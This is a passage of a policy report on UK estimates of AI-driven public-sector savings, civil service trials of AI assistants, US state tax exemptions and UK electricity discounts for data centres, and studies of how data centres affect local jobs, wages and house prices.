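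To estimate the £36 billion, officials divided work into routine and non-routine tasks. When the House of Commons science and technology committee pressed DSIT on the method, the department replied that it had assumed technology could take over every routine task and a tenth of the non-routine ones, as Fudzilla reports. Government Transformation's *Government estimates AI could do 62% of administrative assistant's work* gives some of the shares of work that officials counted as routine, which POLITICO obtained through freedom of information requests. Putting the two together shows how much work the estimate removes:

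| Grade | Routine share of work | Share automated under DSIT's assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Administrative assistant | 62% | 62% + (10% × 38%) = 66% |
| Executive officer | 48% | 48% + (10% × 52%) = 53% |
| Senior civil servant | 0% | 0% + (10% × 100%) = 10% |

Computer Weekly's *Will the government be able to achieve its £45bn savings target through* describes a minister's letter explaining that the original analysis covered central government, the health service and the police, and that officials then extended it to the entire public sector. That adds teachers, care workers and refuse collectors, whose work is very different from an official's. The minister gave an upper bound of £72 billion and called £36 billion the conservative figure, but it does not seem conservative to assume that every routine task will be automated.

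Witnesses to the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee were doubtful. Laura Gilbert, the government's former head of AI, gave evidence in March 2025 (*Oral evidence*, 2025). According to Computer Weekly, she called the method "perfectly good" but the result "a guess". She expected some large, easy gains at the start, then many projects that might each take a year and a half to save 1%. Nick Davies of the Institute for Government, a think tank, told the committee that October that he didn't know what a routine task was, and that the government would struggle to reach £45 billion without serious plans to cut jobs or capital spending.

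Ministers have been careful not to count on the savings. Their letter set no date for them. DSIT expects a "sizable proportion" to be cashable, meaning budgets could fall, but it had not yet worked out the investment needed. Jones (2025), in *Public Sector*, explained for the Treasury that the Spending Review left out the headline figure because it is a long-term estimate. Instead, departments have to save at least 5% by 2028–29. Hoskins (2025), in *An Old Challenge in the New Era*, puts the planned efficiencies at nearly £14 billion a year, driven largely by AI and digital technology. The savings departments have promised are therefore less than a third of the headline figure.

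The government's case does not depend on saving the full £45 billion a year. Officials told the House of Commons committee that £20 billion would go into modernising digital services over the spending period, about double the previous amount. Saving a tenth of the estimate, £4.5 billion a year, would repay that in less than five years. Some of the £20 billion is also for security and replacing old systems, which the state needs anyway. The government's digital projects have sometimes worked very well, such as the automated residency checks for more than 6 million people applying to the EU Settlement Scheme.

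But the record is poor. Hoskins cites official estimates that 28% of government systems depend on unacceptably outdated technology and that only 9% of major IT upgrades are highly likely to succeed. The Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Rewiring the state* (2026) found no detailed, measurable plan, and listed hype about the £45 billion among four barriers to reform. Civil Service World's *Abolishing DSIT risks 'overloading' other departments, committee chair warns* reports that moving the Government Digital Service into DSIT in 2024 caused delays, and ministers have since abolished DSIT.

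### What the office trials found

Governments have also tested AI assistants with their own staff. In the most quoted British result, which appears in Parallel Parliament's *Public Sector*, 20,000 civil servants saved an average of 26 minutes a day with tools such as Microsoft Copilot, which drafts, summarises and searches inside ordinary office software. In a separate trial, public sector engineers reported that coding assistants saved them 56 minutes a day.

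Other trials tested the tools more rigorously. The Department for Business and Trade gave out 1,000 Copilot licences between October and December 2024. Its evaluators surveyed and interviewed users, and watched staff do set tasks with and without the tool. People with Copilot summarised reports faster and better. They made slides about seven minutes faster, but the slides were worse. They were also slower and less accurate when analysing data in spreadsheets. The evaluators found no robust evidence that the time saved had made the department more productive.

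The Department for Work and Pensions compared staff who had Copilot with staff who did not, which is a better test than asking only the users. It estimated that Copilot saved users 19 minutes a day.

| Trial | Participants | Method | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK cross-government | 20,000 civil servants | Users' own estimates | 26 minutes a day saved |
| UK coding assistants | Public sector engineers | Users' own estimates | 56 minutes a day saved |
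| Department for Business and Trade | 1,000 licences | Survey, interviews and observed tasks | Time saved on some tasks, no robust evidence of higher productivity |
| Department for Work and Pensions | About 3,500 licences | Surveys of users and non-users | 19 minutes a day saved |
| Australian government | About 7,600 staff | Mostly users' own estimates | Up to an hour a day saved on some tasks |

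All five trials used tools from 2024 or early 2025, and today's tools can do much more of a job without help. The trials' figures for minutes saved are therefore out of date, but turning saved time into money is still difficult.

### From minutes saved to money saved

The UK's *Government Efficiency Framework* defines efficiency as spending less to achieve the same or greater outputs, or achieving more for the money. Finishing a memo 26 minutes early meets this definition only if the time saved leads to lower spending or more output.

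In an office of 1,000 people who each work 7.4 hours a day and cost £50,000 a year to employ, 26 minutes is 5.9% of each person's day. That time is worth about £2,930 a year per person, or £2.93 million for the office. The assumptions in the table below are invented, but none is extreme.

| What has to hold | Assumption | Value left each year |
|---|---|---|
| Staff save as much time as they report | – | £2.93 million |
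| Their reports are accurate | They save half of what they think | £1.46 million |
| Everyone uses the tool as the trial's users did | 60% do, and the rest don't use it | £0.88 million |
| Saved time goes into useful work | Half of it does | £0.44 million |
| The benefit exceeds the cost | Licences, training and support cost £400 a person | £0.04 million |

These steps remove almost all of the £2.93 million, and the result is very sensitive to each one. If the staff's reports were accurate, the office would gain £0.48 million, about twelve times as much. But there is good reason to doubt the reports, because the software developers in METR's first study believed AI had sped them up when it had slowed them down.

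The remaining £0.44 million is the value of saved staff time, which does not by itself reduce spending. It equals the cost of about nine posts, but the time is spread across 1,000 people at about four minutes a day each. To spend less, the office has to reorganise the work so that nine jobs can go, for example by not replacing people who leave. If managers keep everyone, the benefit has to come from quicker or better decisions, which someone has to measure. In *AI efficiencies* (House of Commons, 2026), a letter to the Cabinet Office, the chair of the Public Accounts Committee asked how officials had arrived at the "curiously specific" 26 minutes, how they would turn time into benefits and whether they had counted the costs.

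Time saved at one stage of a service can also be lost at later stages. Hoskins gives the example of a police force that uses AI to write up witness statements. Officers save time, but if the statements leave things out, prosecutors have to check them and courts have to hear challenges to them. If the courts were already the slowest part of the system, cases take longer than before. A department should therefore find the bottleneck before it buys AI licences for all its staff.

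### Judging the evidence and choosing the uses

In May 2026 the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body that studies the social effects of AI, published a briefing on claims that AI makes the public sector more productive. Markson (2026), in *Public sector AI productivity claims 'require more robust evidence'*, reports that the institute found most studies measure time or cost and not whether services get better. Parker (2026), in *Measuring up*, adds that some surveys ask people how much time AI saved them without letting them answer that a task took longer. Other studies ask an AI model which tasks AI could do, often without consulting anyone who does them. AI companies shape much of the research, and few researchers return after a pilot to see whether the gains lasted.

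The institute's research with social workers shows why the choice of measure matters. Transcription tools could cut their paperwork and leave more time for families, but some managers implied that they might use the time to give each social worker more cases. Measured by cases per worker, productivity would rise, but the service could get worse if stress drove experienced staff to leave.

These criticisms show that the estimates are unreliable, not that the benefits are small. A trial that measures only time saved also misses benefits such as a better decision or the detection of a tumour that a doctor would have overlooked. The institute recommends reporting ranges, checking people's own estimates against observed work, and tracking error rates and user satisfaction over time. None of this would cost much compared with a £20 billion programme. The AI Security Institute has begun this work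 with *AI and the future of work*, a pilot study of common work tasks aimed at a representative sample of British workers.

The Institute for Public Policy Research (IPPR), a centre-left think tank, objects to the policy itself. Powell and Jung (2026), in *Acceleration is not a strategy*, argue that governments have tried to speed AI up without deciding what it is for. They cite IPPR research in which 85% of AI applications aimed at general process improvements and only 15% at specific problems in particular sectors. In health, firms concentrate on diagnosis and treatment and neglect prevention. Some of the government's own projects are very modest, including one that converts text to British spelling.

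Powell and Jung would have the state choose the uses that matter most and push AI towards them:

- Engineers would work inside schools, hospitals and councils, and find out from front-line staff where AI would help.
- Public bodies would pay suppliers for results, such as fewer hospital admissions, and not for software licences.
- Regulation would create demand, for example by requiring a rising share of data centres to use AI to shift their electricity use away from peak hours.

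The first proposal deals with the bottleneck problem directly, because an engineer on a ward can see what is delaying patients. It also fits the market-failure argument, since one hospital's discovery is useful to every other hospital. The 85% figure is weaker support than it looks, because it counts applications without measuring their value. A general tool that saves every nurse ten minutes could be worth more than a specialised one that helps a few hundred patients.

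Paying for results is attractive because the public pays less if the technology fails. But the department has to know what would have happened without the technology. If hospital admissions fall by 5% after a mild winter, the supplier will want to be paid even if the weather caused the fall. A fair contract needs a comparison group of similar hospitals without the tool, and it has to stop the supplier from picking the healthiest patients. Powell and Jung accept that governments currently have little capacity for such contracts, so governments would need to hire people who can write and check them before buying much AI this way.

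## Tax exemptions and cheaper electricity for data centres

The United States supports data centres mainly through state tax exemptions. Legislators decide which data centres qualify, but the cost depends on how much equipment the companies buy, whereas an adoption programme costs roughly what a government decides to spend on it.

### How a sales tax exemption works

Virginia has the largest cluster of data centres in the world. To qualify for the state's sales tax exemption, a company signs an agreement to invest at least $150 million and create at least 50 jobs that pay at least one and a half times the local average wage. The company and its tenants can then buy servers, cabling, cooling equipment and backup generators without paying the usual tax of about 6%. The state legislature's auditor, the Joint Legislative Audit and Review Commission (JLARC), estimates that building and equipping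 a typical modern data centre costs $250 million to $325 million. The exemption saves the data centre's owner $9 million to $15.5 million at the start.

The owner of an exempt data centre saves tax again each time it replaces the servers. JLARC estimates that data centres replace their computer equipment about every five years. Walczak (2026), in *Sound Policies, Not Subsidies*, puts the figure at three years for the most advanced servers, though owners often use the old ones for less demanding work for another two or three years. Walczak also describes a model data centre costing $1 billion, which at average tax rates would save $58.3 million in its first year and about $9.7 million in each later year. Even if the site never expanded, it would save about $243 million over 20 years, more than four times the first year's saving.

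*Cloudy With a Loss of Spending Control* (LeRoy and Tarczynska, 2025), a report for Good Jobs First, a group critical of business subsidies, found no state that limited how much one company could save through the exemptions, or how much revenue the state could give up in a year. States do require a minimum investment, but most set it when data centres were far smaller, so almost every new one qualifies. A state knows the most it will pay when it awards a fixed grant, but it learns the cost of an exemption only after companies have bought the equipment. Because the tax is a percentage of the price, expensive AI chips raise that cost further.

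### Why the costs overran

The published cost of these exemptions has risen very fast, for several different reasons.

| State | Change in the annual cost | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Texas | From $130 million to $1 billion, both forecasts for fiscal 2025 | Officials underestimated the industry's growth |
| Virginia, state share only | From $81 million to $411 million, both for fiscal 2022 | Evaluators changed their method |
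| Virginia, state and local | From $673.5 million in fiscal 2022 to $1.94 billion in fiscal 2025 | Companies bought more equipment |
| Illinois | From $10 million in 2020 to $371 million in 2023 | Companies bought more equipment |
| Ohio | To about $1.6 billion, nearly 12 times the first estimates | Companies bought more than officials expected |

The Texas comptroller made the two forecasts 23 months apart, and now expects the exemption to cost $1.7 billion in 2030. Virginia's total for 2025, from the Virginia Department of Taxation's *Biennial Data Center Retail Sales and Use Tax Exemption Report* (2026), is 5.85% of the $33.2 billion of equipment and software that companies bought tax-free that year.

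For more than a decade, Virginia did not know how much its data centre tax exemption cost. Officials previously estimated the cost at $80 million to $100 million a year, according to JLARC's *Economic Development Incentives 2025* (2025). After the state required companies to report their purchases, the estimate of the state's own share for fiscal 2024 was over $1 billion, or 79% of Virginia's spending on economic development incentives that year.

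The researchers who first evaluated Georgia's exemption couldn't use tax records, because so few companies had claimed it that publishing a total might have revealed information about individual taxpayers. They relied instead on company websites, press releases and people in the industry, according to the Washington Examiner's *30% of Georgia’s data centers traced to 2018 tax break*. Georgia gave up $472 million in tax revenue in fiscal 2025, and the state's estimate for fiscal 2026 is $2.5 billion, more than five times as much. Other states may also be surprised by their losses, since LeRoy and Tarczynska found that 12 of the 32 states with such programmes published no total for the revenue they gave up.

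These figures show that legislators lost control of the exemptions, but not how much money the states lost. That depends on the share of data centres that would not have been built in the state without the exemption.

### Virginia's evaluation

JLARC estimates what Virginia gets for each $1 million of state tax that it exempts, and compares the result with the state's other incentives.

| | Data centre exemption | Average Virginia incentive |
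|---|---|---|
| Jobs, per $1 million | 84 | 58 |
| Personal income, per $1 million | $6 million | $5 million |
| State GDP, per $1 million | $10 million | $9 million |
| State revenue returned, per $1 | 48 cents | 41 cents |

JLARC calls these benefits moderate and concludes that the exemption "does not pay for itself" in state revenue. The job and income figures are estimates from an input-output model. About 80% of the jobs JLARC attributes to the industry are in the construction phase, so they last only as long as companies keep building.

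An opinion column in Cardinal News, a Virginia news site, treats the income figures as a 6.1 to 1 return on the state's investment. But the income goes to workers, not the state, and many of them would have earned a wage elsewhere. The column's comparison of incentives is stronger. Virginia's other tax exemptions return only 17 cents per dollar, so a legislator who wants to save money might start with those.

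JLARC's results depend on the assumption that 90% of the investment would not have come to Virginia without the exemption. The Department of Taxation also used 90%, but it reports that JLARC assumed as much as 100% in a more recent analysis.

If JLARC is right that 90% of the equipment would have gone to other states without the exemption, its conclusion is too harsh, because Virginia could have collected only 10 cents of each exempted dollar. Assuming that the 48 cents excludes centres that would have come anyway, the state gains 48 cents, loses 10 and ends up 38 cents ahead before it pays for any public services.

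The Department of Taxation has a more favourable headline figure. It expects the investments of fiscal 2024 and 2025 to bring in $5.35 billion of state and local tax over five years, or 1.7 times the $3.23 billion exempted. About two thirds of that revenue goes to local governments, which JLARC's 48 cents leaves out. The agency that recruits companies to Virginia built the model, although outside academics reviewed it, and some of its choices are generous:

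- The ratio of 1.7 credits the exemption with all the revenue, including tax from centres that would have come anyway.
- The model treats existing jobs as jobs that the exemption saved, on the theory that a centre might close if it could not replace its servers tax-free.
- The agency ran one five-year calculation for 2024 and another for 2025, then added them together. Someone who worked at a data centre throughout seems to count in both, so the total includes some of the same taxes twice.

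The department also made a large mistake in the other direction. It estimates that Virginia and its localities would be nearly $1.3 billion worse off without the exemption. It reaches this figure by subtracting the exempted $3.23 billion from the $5.35 billion of revenue, which never included that money. Without this subtraction, the department's own assumptions imply a gain from the exemption of about $4.5 billion.

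### If fewer data centres depend on the exemption

Georgia's evaluators attributed only 30% of the state's data centres to its tax break. The earlier break-even formula shows the result if the share were also 30% in Virginia, assuming every other figure stayed the same and public services cost nothing.

| But-for share | State budget, per $1 of state tax exempted | State and local budgets, for purchases in fiscal 2024 and 2025 |
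|---|---|---|
| 90% (JLARC) | +38 cents | +$4.5 billion |
| 65% | 0 | +$2.3 billion |
| 38% | −42 cents | 0 |
| 30% (Georgia) | −54 cents | −$0.7 billion |
| 24% (Minnesota in 2024) | −63 cents | −$1.2 billion |

Whether Virginia's exemption is a very good deal or a substantial loss depends on the share of data centre activity that would not have happened without it, which nobody has measured well. Including local taxes lowers the break-even share from about 65% to 38%, but Georgia's estimate of the share is still below 38%.

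Some evidence suggests that a high share of data centres would have gone elsewhere without the exemption. Virginia was losing projects to North Carolina and other states before it introduced its own. JLARC notes that almost all the main American data centre markets are in states that exempt the equipment or have no sales tax. The exceptions are California and northern New Jersey, whose markets are small for places so close to Silicon Valley and Wall Street. According to Walczak, California has 11.7% of the existing data centres in the seven leading states but only 3.7% of the planned ones, though Walczak acknowledges that the state has other high costs besides tax. Companies told JLARC that the exemption was a key consideration, but they had an incentive to say so even if it wasn't.

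Other evidence points to a lower share. Officials from the Texas comptroller's office told state senators that data centres shared by several tenants would probably keep coming without an exemption, according to Texas Policy Research's *Texas Senate Lawmakers Reexamine Data Center Tax Breaks*. In 2020 Virginia cut its requirements for economically distressed areas to $75 million and 10 jobs, but very few data centres made use of the change. Many of those areas lack the high-voltage lines and large flat sites that data centres need whatever the tax rate.

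The but-for share should probably be estimated separately for different types of data centre. Cloud services and shared centres often have to be close to their customers, so a state with large cities will get many of them even without an exemption. A company training an AI model can do it almost anywhere with enough power, so it can choose between states on cost. An exemption limited to centres that train AI models would probably have a higher but-for share and cost much less.

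### Is the exemption a subsidy?

Walczak, writing for the National Taxpayers Union, which campaigns for lower taxes, thinks this calculation starts from a mistake. In Walczak's view, the exemption is normal tax design that states confusingly call an incentive.

The argument for these exemptions is that a sales tax should fall on what households buy and not on firms' equipment, because a tax on equipment feeds into other prices, which economists call tax pyramiding. Supermarkets use data centres to process payments, track stock and plan deliveries, so taxing data centre equipment affects even the price of food, which most states choose not to tax.

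States accept this reasoning for factories. Of the 45 states with a sales tax, 41 automatically exempt manufacturing machinery, while only New York and West Virginia do the same for all data centres. Walczak's explanation is that legislators had defined production in terms of physical goods, and when data centres grew, they offered the same relief as a reward for investment and jobs. Few people object to Texas's manufacturing exemption, though it costs the state $11.5 billion a year, about 11 times as much as its data centre exemption.

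The principle is sound, and the exemption does treat large data centres much like car factories. But it also favours them over smaller data centres. In most of Virginia, a company that builds its own $20 million data centre pays tax on its servers, while one that builds a $200 million centre and hires enough people does not. Both use the servers to produce something, so there is no reason in tax theory to treat them differently. Walczak would rather exempt every data centre automatically, but most states do not do this.

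Some of Walczak's other claims are weaker. Walczak argues that the unexpected growth of data centres has not cost Ohio any revenue, but this is true only of centres that would not have come without the exemption. Walczak also cites research in which states raise their output by 0.4% by cutting taxes on business inputs by a quarter and making up the revenue with a higher rate on everything else. This supports a general reform, but it is little evidence for relief for one industry.

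Walczak estimates that removing the exemption could raise the total tax rate on a data centre's profits to 88.6% over ten years. This assumes that a $1 billion data centre makes a profit of only $33 million a year. The yearly sales tax on replacement servers would take 29% of that profit, but less than 10% if the centre made $100 million.

LeRoy and Tarczynska argue that the exemptions meet the accounting definition of a tax abatement, because the company promises something in return, and that governments should therefore publish the cost every year. They are right, even if Walczak is right about tax theory. If the exemption is ordinary tax treatment, a state should give it to every business and stop asking how many jobs it creates, but if it is an incentive, the state should ask whether the company would have come anyway. Virginia requires jobs and investment in return, so its legislators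 have treated it as an incentive.

### The reversals of 2026

In 2026 several states decided that their exemptions had been too generous. Virginia's legislature finished its regular session without a budget, largely because of a dispute over the state's tax exemption for data centres. Senate leaders wanted to end it, while the House wanted to keep it until 2035 and require cleaner energy in return. Just before the 1 July deadline, negotiators agreed to keep the exemption and add a new tax of 1.1 cents per kilowatt-hour on data centres' electricity use, according to The Commonwealth Institute, a research group in Virginia.

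JLARC put the industry's power use in 2024 at about 5,050 megawatts. If the industry used that much power all year and every data centre paid the tax, the tax would raise about $490 million, a quarter of what the exemption cost in 2025. By Walczak's reasoning, a tax on electricity is another tax on a business input. Its advantage over a sales tax on servers is that it encourages companies to replace old, inefficient machines, which a sales tax encourages them to keep for longer.

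Other states acted on the exemption itself:

- In Ohio, Governor Mike DeWine stopped new exemptions in May while a legislative committee studies the industry.
- In Arizona, Governor Katie Hobbs signed a budget in June that stops new exemptions for three years.
- Washington State kept its exemption for new data centres but ended it for replacement servers in existing ones.

(New York left its tax rules alone but imposed a one-year ban on building large data centres.)

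Washington's change probably raises the most money for each data centre it drives away. A company that has already paid for a building and a grid connection is unlikely to abandon them over a tax on servers, so the but-for share for replacements should be low, at least for some years. But these companies invested on the understanding that the exemption would last until at least 2048, and Walczak warns that breaking such assurances will make businesses in every industry trust the state less. A state could avoid this by changing the terms only for new agreements, as Ohio and Arizona have done, although it would then wait much longer for the money.

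The reversals will at least produce better evidence. JLARC's 90% estimate will look more believable if companies move their plans from Ohio and Arizona to states that still exempt equipment, while Georgia's 30% estimate will look more believable if they keep building at the same pace in those two states.

### Britain's discounts near surplus wind

Outside the United States, consumption taxes generally fall only on the value each business adds, so data centre owners do not need a special exemption for servers. The British government has concentrated on electricity instead. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Delivering AI Growth Zones* (2025) promises data centres in the zones an electricity discount from April 2027, subject to legislation. The discount will be worth up to £24 per megawatt-hour in Scotland, £16 in Cumbria and £14 in the North East, and ministers will review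 it in 2030.

On a windy day, Scottish wind farms can generate more electricity than Scotland uses, and the power lines to England can't carry all of the surplus. The grid operator then pays some wind farms to switch off and pays power stations further south to replace the lost power. Customers cover these "constraint costs" in their bills. A data centre in Scotland can use some of the surplus, which reduces these costs. The government intends to pass that saving to the data centre by charging it less than its normal share of the electricity system's costs.

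DSIT says a 500-megawatt data centre could save up to £80 million a year. Running at full power all year, the centre would use 500 × 8,760 = 4.38 million megawatt-hours, and a discount of £24 per megawatt-hour would save it £105 million. DSIT's figure therefore implies an average load of 76% of the maximum, which is plausible for a site that runs day and night but keeps some capacity spare. The £80 million figure applies only to Scotland. At the same load, the discount would be worth about £53 million in Cumbria and £47 million in the North East.

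Officials also say that the discount will cost other customers nothing. That is possible, but it depends on two things.

A data centre uses power all the time, but it reduces constraint costs only when the lines are full. If the lines are full a third of the time, the centre has to save the system £72 per megawatt-hour in those hours to justify a discount of £24 on every megawatt-hour it uses. The government has not settled the method, and the words "up to" allow it to pay less.

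The discount also has to change where companies build. If a company would have chosen Scotland anyway, constraint costs would have fallen without a discount, and other customers would have kept the saving. With the discount, those customers pay no more than before, but they lose a reduction in their bills. The but-for share therefore matters for electricity discounts as it does for tax exemptions.

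The case also weakens as more data centres arrive. Alexander (2026), in *'Completely lacking in teeth'*, reports at least 6 gigawatts of planned or announced projects in Scotland. The National Energy System Operator (NESO), which runs the grid, has suggested that up to 20% of future data centre demand could go there. Its scenarios have 4 to 6 gigawatts of data centres across Great Britain by 2030, so Scotland's share would be about 1 gigawatt. A source at NESO told Alexander that even this was not a forecast or a target. One gigawatt of data centres might mostly use surplus wind, but six would also need a great deal of power on calm days, and could require the new lines and power stations that the policy is meant to reduce the need for.

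Critics point to Ireland, where data centres used 23% of the country's electricity in 2025. Paul Murphy, a member of the Irish parliament, told Alexander that the centres had absorbed all the renewable capacity added since 2017. Ireland's data centres were built mainly around Dublin, so this is not good evidence against putting them near surplus wind power, but it does show how quickly they can use up a surplus.

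### Priority for the grid

Many developers would probably value an early grid connection more than a discount. CMS's *Once shaken, now stirred* (2025) reports that the contracted demand waiting to connect to the British grid rose from 41 gigawatts in November 2024 to 125 gigawatts in June 2025, and that data centres accounted for much of the increase. New power stations had to fit regional limits to keep their place in the queue, but large users only had to show that they were ready, for example by having rights to the land, so they could easily join the queue with projects that might never happen.

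The government plans to make it harder to join the grid connection queue, remove speculative projects and give the freed capacity to projects it considers strategic. It will also be able to reserve capacity for them at particular connection points. The law firm Burges Salmon says the energy department will decide how to identify strategic demand. DSIT expects its package to bring power to the Growth Zones up to five years sooner.

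Delays stop some projects. Koopman reports that Microsoft withdrew from a planned AI data centre in Essex after problems securing power threatened its timetable. But Koopman also describes research by Science Works, which found that only 13% of Britain's planned data centre capacity was under construction and that more than two fifths had no announced tenants. If the government gives priority to a centre with no customers, other users wait longer without any benefit in return.

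### The Data Centre Covenant

The covenant of October 2026 sets out what the government wants in exchange for this priority. HM Treasury groups the voluntary conditions under five headings:

- **Electricity bills.** Data centres should cover the energy costs they create, make credible commitments to the grid capacity they ask for, and support investment in clean power.
- **Local communities.** Strategic centres should agree a Local Benefit Plan with the area, with "substantial investment" that reflects their size. This comes on top of the contributions that planning law already requires.
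- **Environment.** New centres should need no more than 1.3 units of electricity in total for each unit that reaches the computing equipment. They should use little public water and supply their waste heat to nearby buildings where possible, and strategic centres should report on their energy, water and emissions every year.
- **Jobs and suppliers.** Data centres should create lasting local jobs, pay for apprenticeships and favour British suppliers. The government expects the most important sites to help develop and use British AI hardware.
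- **Security.** Data centres should provide reliable computing for the health service and other public services, work with the National Cyber Security Centre, and take part in exercises on which services to protect first in a crisis.

A group of ministers can reserve grid connections for projects with enough strategic value, reallocate capacity to them from projects that leave the queue, and help transfer connection contracts from other data centres. Temporary generators are a last resort if none of this provides power in time. They are hard to reconcile with the clean power condition, and several large projects are already considering gas turbines. A government spokesperson told Alexander that there would be exceptions "only in extremely limited circumstances".

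Only the covenant's efficiency condition includes a number. The Treasury has not yet defined "strategic", and Bot Mutiny's *UK Data Centre Covenant Sets Five Tests for Data Centres* (2026) found no sum for local investment and no penalty for missing a test. Kat Jones of Action to Protect Rural Scotland, which coordinates campaigns against data centres, calls the covenant "completely lacking in teeth". Lawyers in Law360's *UK Data Centre Covenant May Cloud Investment Decisions* say unclear conditions make it harder for developers to decide whether to invest.

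Jones slightly overstates the point, because the government can refuse priority to a company that won't agree to the conditions, and a faster connection may be worth more to that company than any likely fine. But this power is strongest before the data centre is connected, and most of the promises, such as apprenticeships and annual reports, are due afterwards. To enforce them, ministers would have to write them into a contract with figures and dates, under which the company repays or loses the discount if it fails to deliver. Virginia's agreements already require companies to repay the tax if they miss their targets for jobs and investment.

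## What data centres bring to the places that host them

A place that hosts a data centre may gain jobs, higher wages and a lot of tax revenue. Its residents may also pay more for housing and electricity. Most of the job figures that politicians quote come from models that count everyone who works on a project, including people who would have had a job anyway. Economists' recent estimates of the net gain range from zero to more than 4,000 jobs in a typical host county.

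### Two ways to estimate the jobs

As *Environmental and Economic Implications of Artificial Intelligence Data Centers* (2026) explains, an input-output model multiplies the money a project will spend locally by a fixed number of jobs per dollar. This gives the direct jobs in building and running the data centre. Further multipliers add indirect jobs at suppliers, and induced jobs in the shops and restaurants where both groups of workers spend their wages.

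The result is a gross figure. According to Hicks in *Data Centers and Local Job Creation*, the method treats every new post as a new job for the region, as if someone out of work were always available to fill it. A causal study instead compares places that got a data centre with similar places that did not.

Suppose a new data centre opens in a county and hires 50 permanent staff. An input-output model might add 40 jobs at suppliers and 30 in shops and restaurants, for a total of 120. But if 70 of the 120 workers already had jobs in the county, and their old employers replace only ten of them, the county loses 60 jobs elsewhere. The net gain is then 60 jobs, half the model's estimate.

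A causal study can estimate a data centre's effect on local employment without tracking individual workers, by comparing the host county with a similar county that has no data centre. If employment grows from 50,000 to 51,060 in the host county and from 50,000 to 51,000 in the other, the estimated effect is 60 jobs. Someone who looked only at the host county might credit the data centre with all 1,060.

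Sixty jobs is 0.12% of the county's employment, and a county can gain or lose more than that when one large shop opens or closes. The effect of a single data centre would therefore be hard to detect in a study of total employment. If such a study does find a large effect, something besides the permanent staff must explain it.

Input-output models can still give a fairly good estimate of how many people will work on a project. Hicks cites a careful one from Nebraska, which attributed 154 construction jobs a year and 37 permanent jobs to a data centre, and his own estimates for the industries most directly involved are similar. People go wrong when they read the gross figure as a net gain, especially for a whole country. In Straight Arrow's *What satellite images of the night sky say about the economic impact*, an American trade group credits the industry with 4.7 million jobs in 2023. Data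 processing and hosting employs a little over 500,000 people, so about nine in ten of those jobs are in other industries, and many of the workers would have found other work.

### What the causal studies found

Hicks, an economist at Ball State University, compared employment across the 254 counties of Texas between 2000 and 2024. He found no statistically significant gain in information jobs from data centre openings, however broadly or narrowly he defined the industry. Each opening added about 195 jobs in non-residential construction.

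Some of the apparent growth in data centre work may come from reclassified jobs. Since 2010, American telecoms carriers have lost 294,000 jobs while data processing has gained 256,000, and Hicks suspects that some of the same workers are now counted under a new industry code. He concludes that job creation cannot justify tax incentives for data centres, and he may be right. But his central estimate for data processing was 153 jobs per data centre, with a margin of error too wide to distinguish it from zero, so "zero net jobs" is too strong a reading of his results.

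In *Data centers boost jobs 4% in cities*, Yue and Zeng (2026) found much larger effects. They compared American counties before and after their first data centre opened with similar counties that had none. Employment rose by about 0.9% in the first three years and by 3.5% in the longer term, while wages eventually rose by 5% and the number of businesses by 4.7%. Almost all the gain was in metropolitan counties, where employment rose by 4.1%. In less populous counties, the effect on jobs and wages was negligible, probably because city firms can supply the contractors, equipment and professional services that a rural county has to bring in.

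Companies choose where to build, though, and they may choose counties that are about to grow. *Data Centers and Local Economies in the Age of AI* (Alvarez, Argente and colleagues, 2026) tries to correct for this with two instrumental variables, which are factors that make a county more likely to get data centres but should not otherwise affect its economy. The first is how close the county was to a long-distance fibre cable, and the second is its share of the country's urban college-educated population in 1980. The study multiplies each by the growth of data centres abroad and follows the counties from 1995 to 2020.

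In counties where data centre revenue was about 2.7 times as high, employment was 3.9% higher by 2020. The number of tax returns and the total wages on them both rose by 5.9%, so these counties had more earners, but average pay was about the same. House prices were roughly 8.5% higher.

The second instrument is doubtful. Growth abroad is the same for every American county, so the comparison at any one date depends entirely on the local traits. Counties with large educated cities did well after 1995 for many reasons besides data centres. When the economists compared counties only with others in the same state, the effect on house prices remained, but the gain in employment fell to 2.6% and was no longer statistically significant.

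In a revised version, Alvarez and colleagues replaced both instruments with measures of how cheaply companies could lay fibre across the local terrain and where they could connect to it. The new instruments are more credible because they do not predict how counties fared before the data centre boom. The study still finds increases in employment, wages and house prices.

Dany Bahar and Greg Wright have changed their results the most. Their first version, *Data Centers and Local Labor Markets* (2026), covered about 770 data centres and looked at 93 counties that got their first large one between 2008 and 2024. It compared each county with a weighted average of other counties whose employment had previously followed the same path. Total private employment rose by 4% to 5%, or about 4,400 jobs in the median host county, and wages rose by about 3%.

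For the revision, Bahar and Wright roughly doubled the sample and used a new control group, made up of places where companies announced 52 data centres and then cancelled them. *New evidence on data center employment effects* reports that employment rose by 56% in data processing and 43% in telecoms over the first decade. Because both sectors started small, these increases together come to roughly 100 to 200 jobs in a typical host county. Wages did not change, and home prices rose by 2% to 5%. The new summary no longer includes the earlier estimate of a 4% to 5% rise in total employment.

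Cancelled projects make a better comparison because those places had also attracted a developer with their land, power and fibre. However, there are only fifty-two of them, and if companies cancelled because the local economy was weakening, the comparison would overstate the benefits of the data centres that went ahead.

| Study | Jobs | Pay | House prices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hicks, Texas | No significant net gain | – | – |
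| Yue and Zeng | +3.5% | +5% | – |
| Alvarez and colleagues, first version | +3.9% | About the same per earner | About +8.5% |
| Bahar and Wright, first version | +4% to 5% | About +3% | No significant change |
| Bahar and Wright, revised | 100 to 200 in data processing and telecoms | No change | +2% to 5% |

Higher house prices benefit owners but hurt renters and would-be buyers. If Bahar and Wright's revised results are right, a tenant with an ordinary job in the county may be slightly worse off, because rents tend to follow house prices while wages stay the same.

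### Where 1,750 jobs could come from

In a county with 50,000 jobs, an increase of 3.5% is 1,750 jobs. A typical data centre might employ 50 people once it is running. Bahar and Wright give a range of 50 to 200 for the largest sites, and Georgia Tech's *Data Centers Are Booming. Who Benefits?* gives "often fewer than 100" for rural ones. If a data centre employs 50 people, each of those jobs would have to bring 34 others to the county to reach 1,750.

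Research on other industries finds much smaller effects. Bahar and Wright cite estimates of 1.6 extra local jobs for each manufacturing job and 2.5 for each high-tech job. At 2.5, a site with 50 staff would bring 175 jobs in all, a tenth of the 1,750. That is also within the range of Bahar and Wright's revised estimate.

Construction explains some of the gap. Companies often build a campus in phases over many years, so construction workers may still be there long after the first phase opens. Yue and Zeng found a 16% rise in building permits, and Bahar and Wright, in the first version of their study, attributed about 700 construction jobs to data centres in the median host county. Those jobs last only while companies keep building, as in Virginia.

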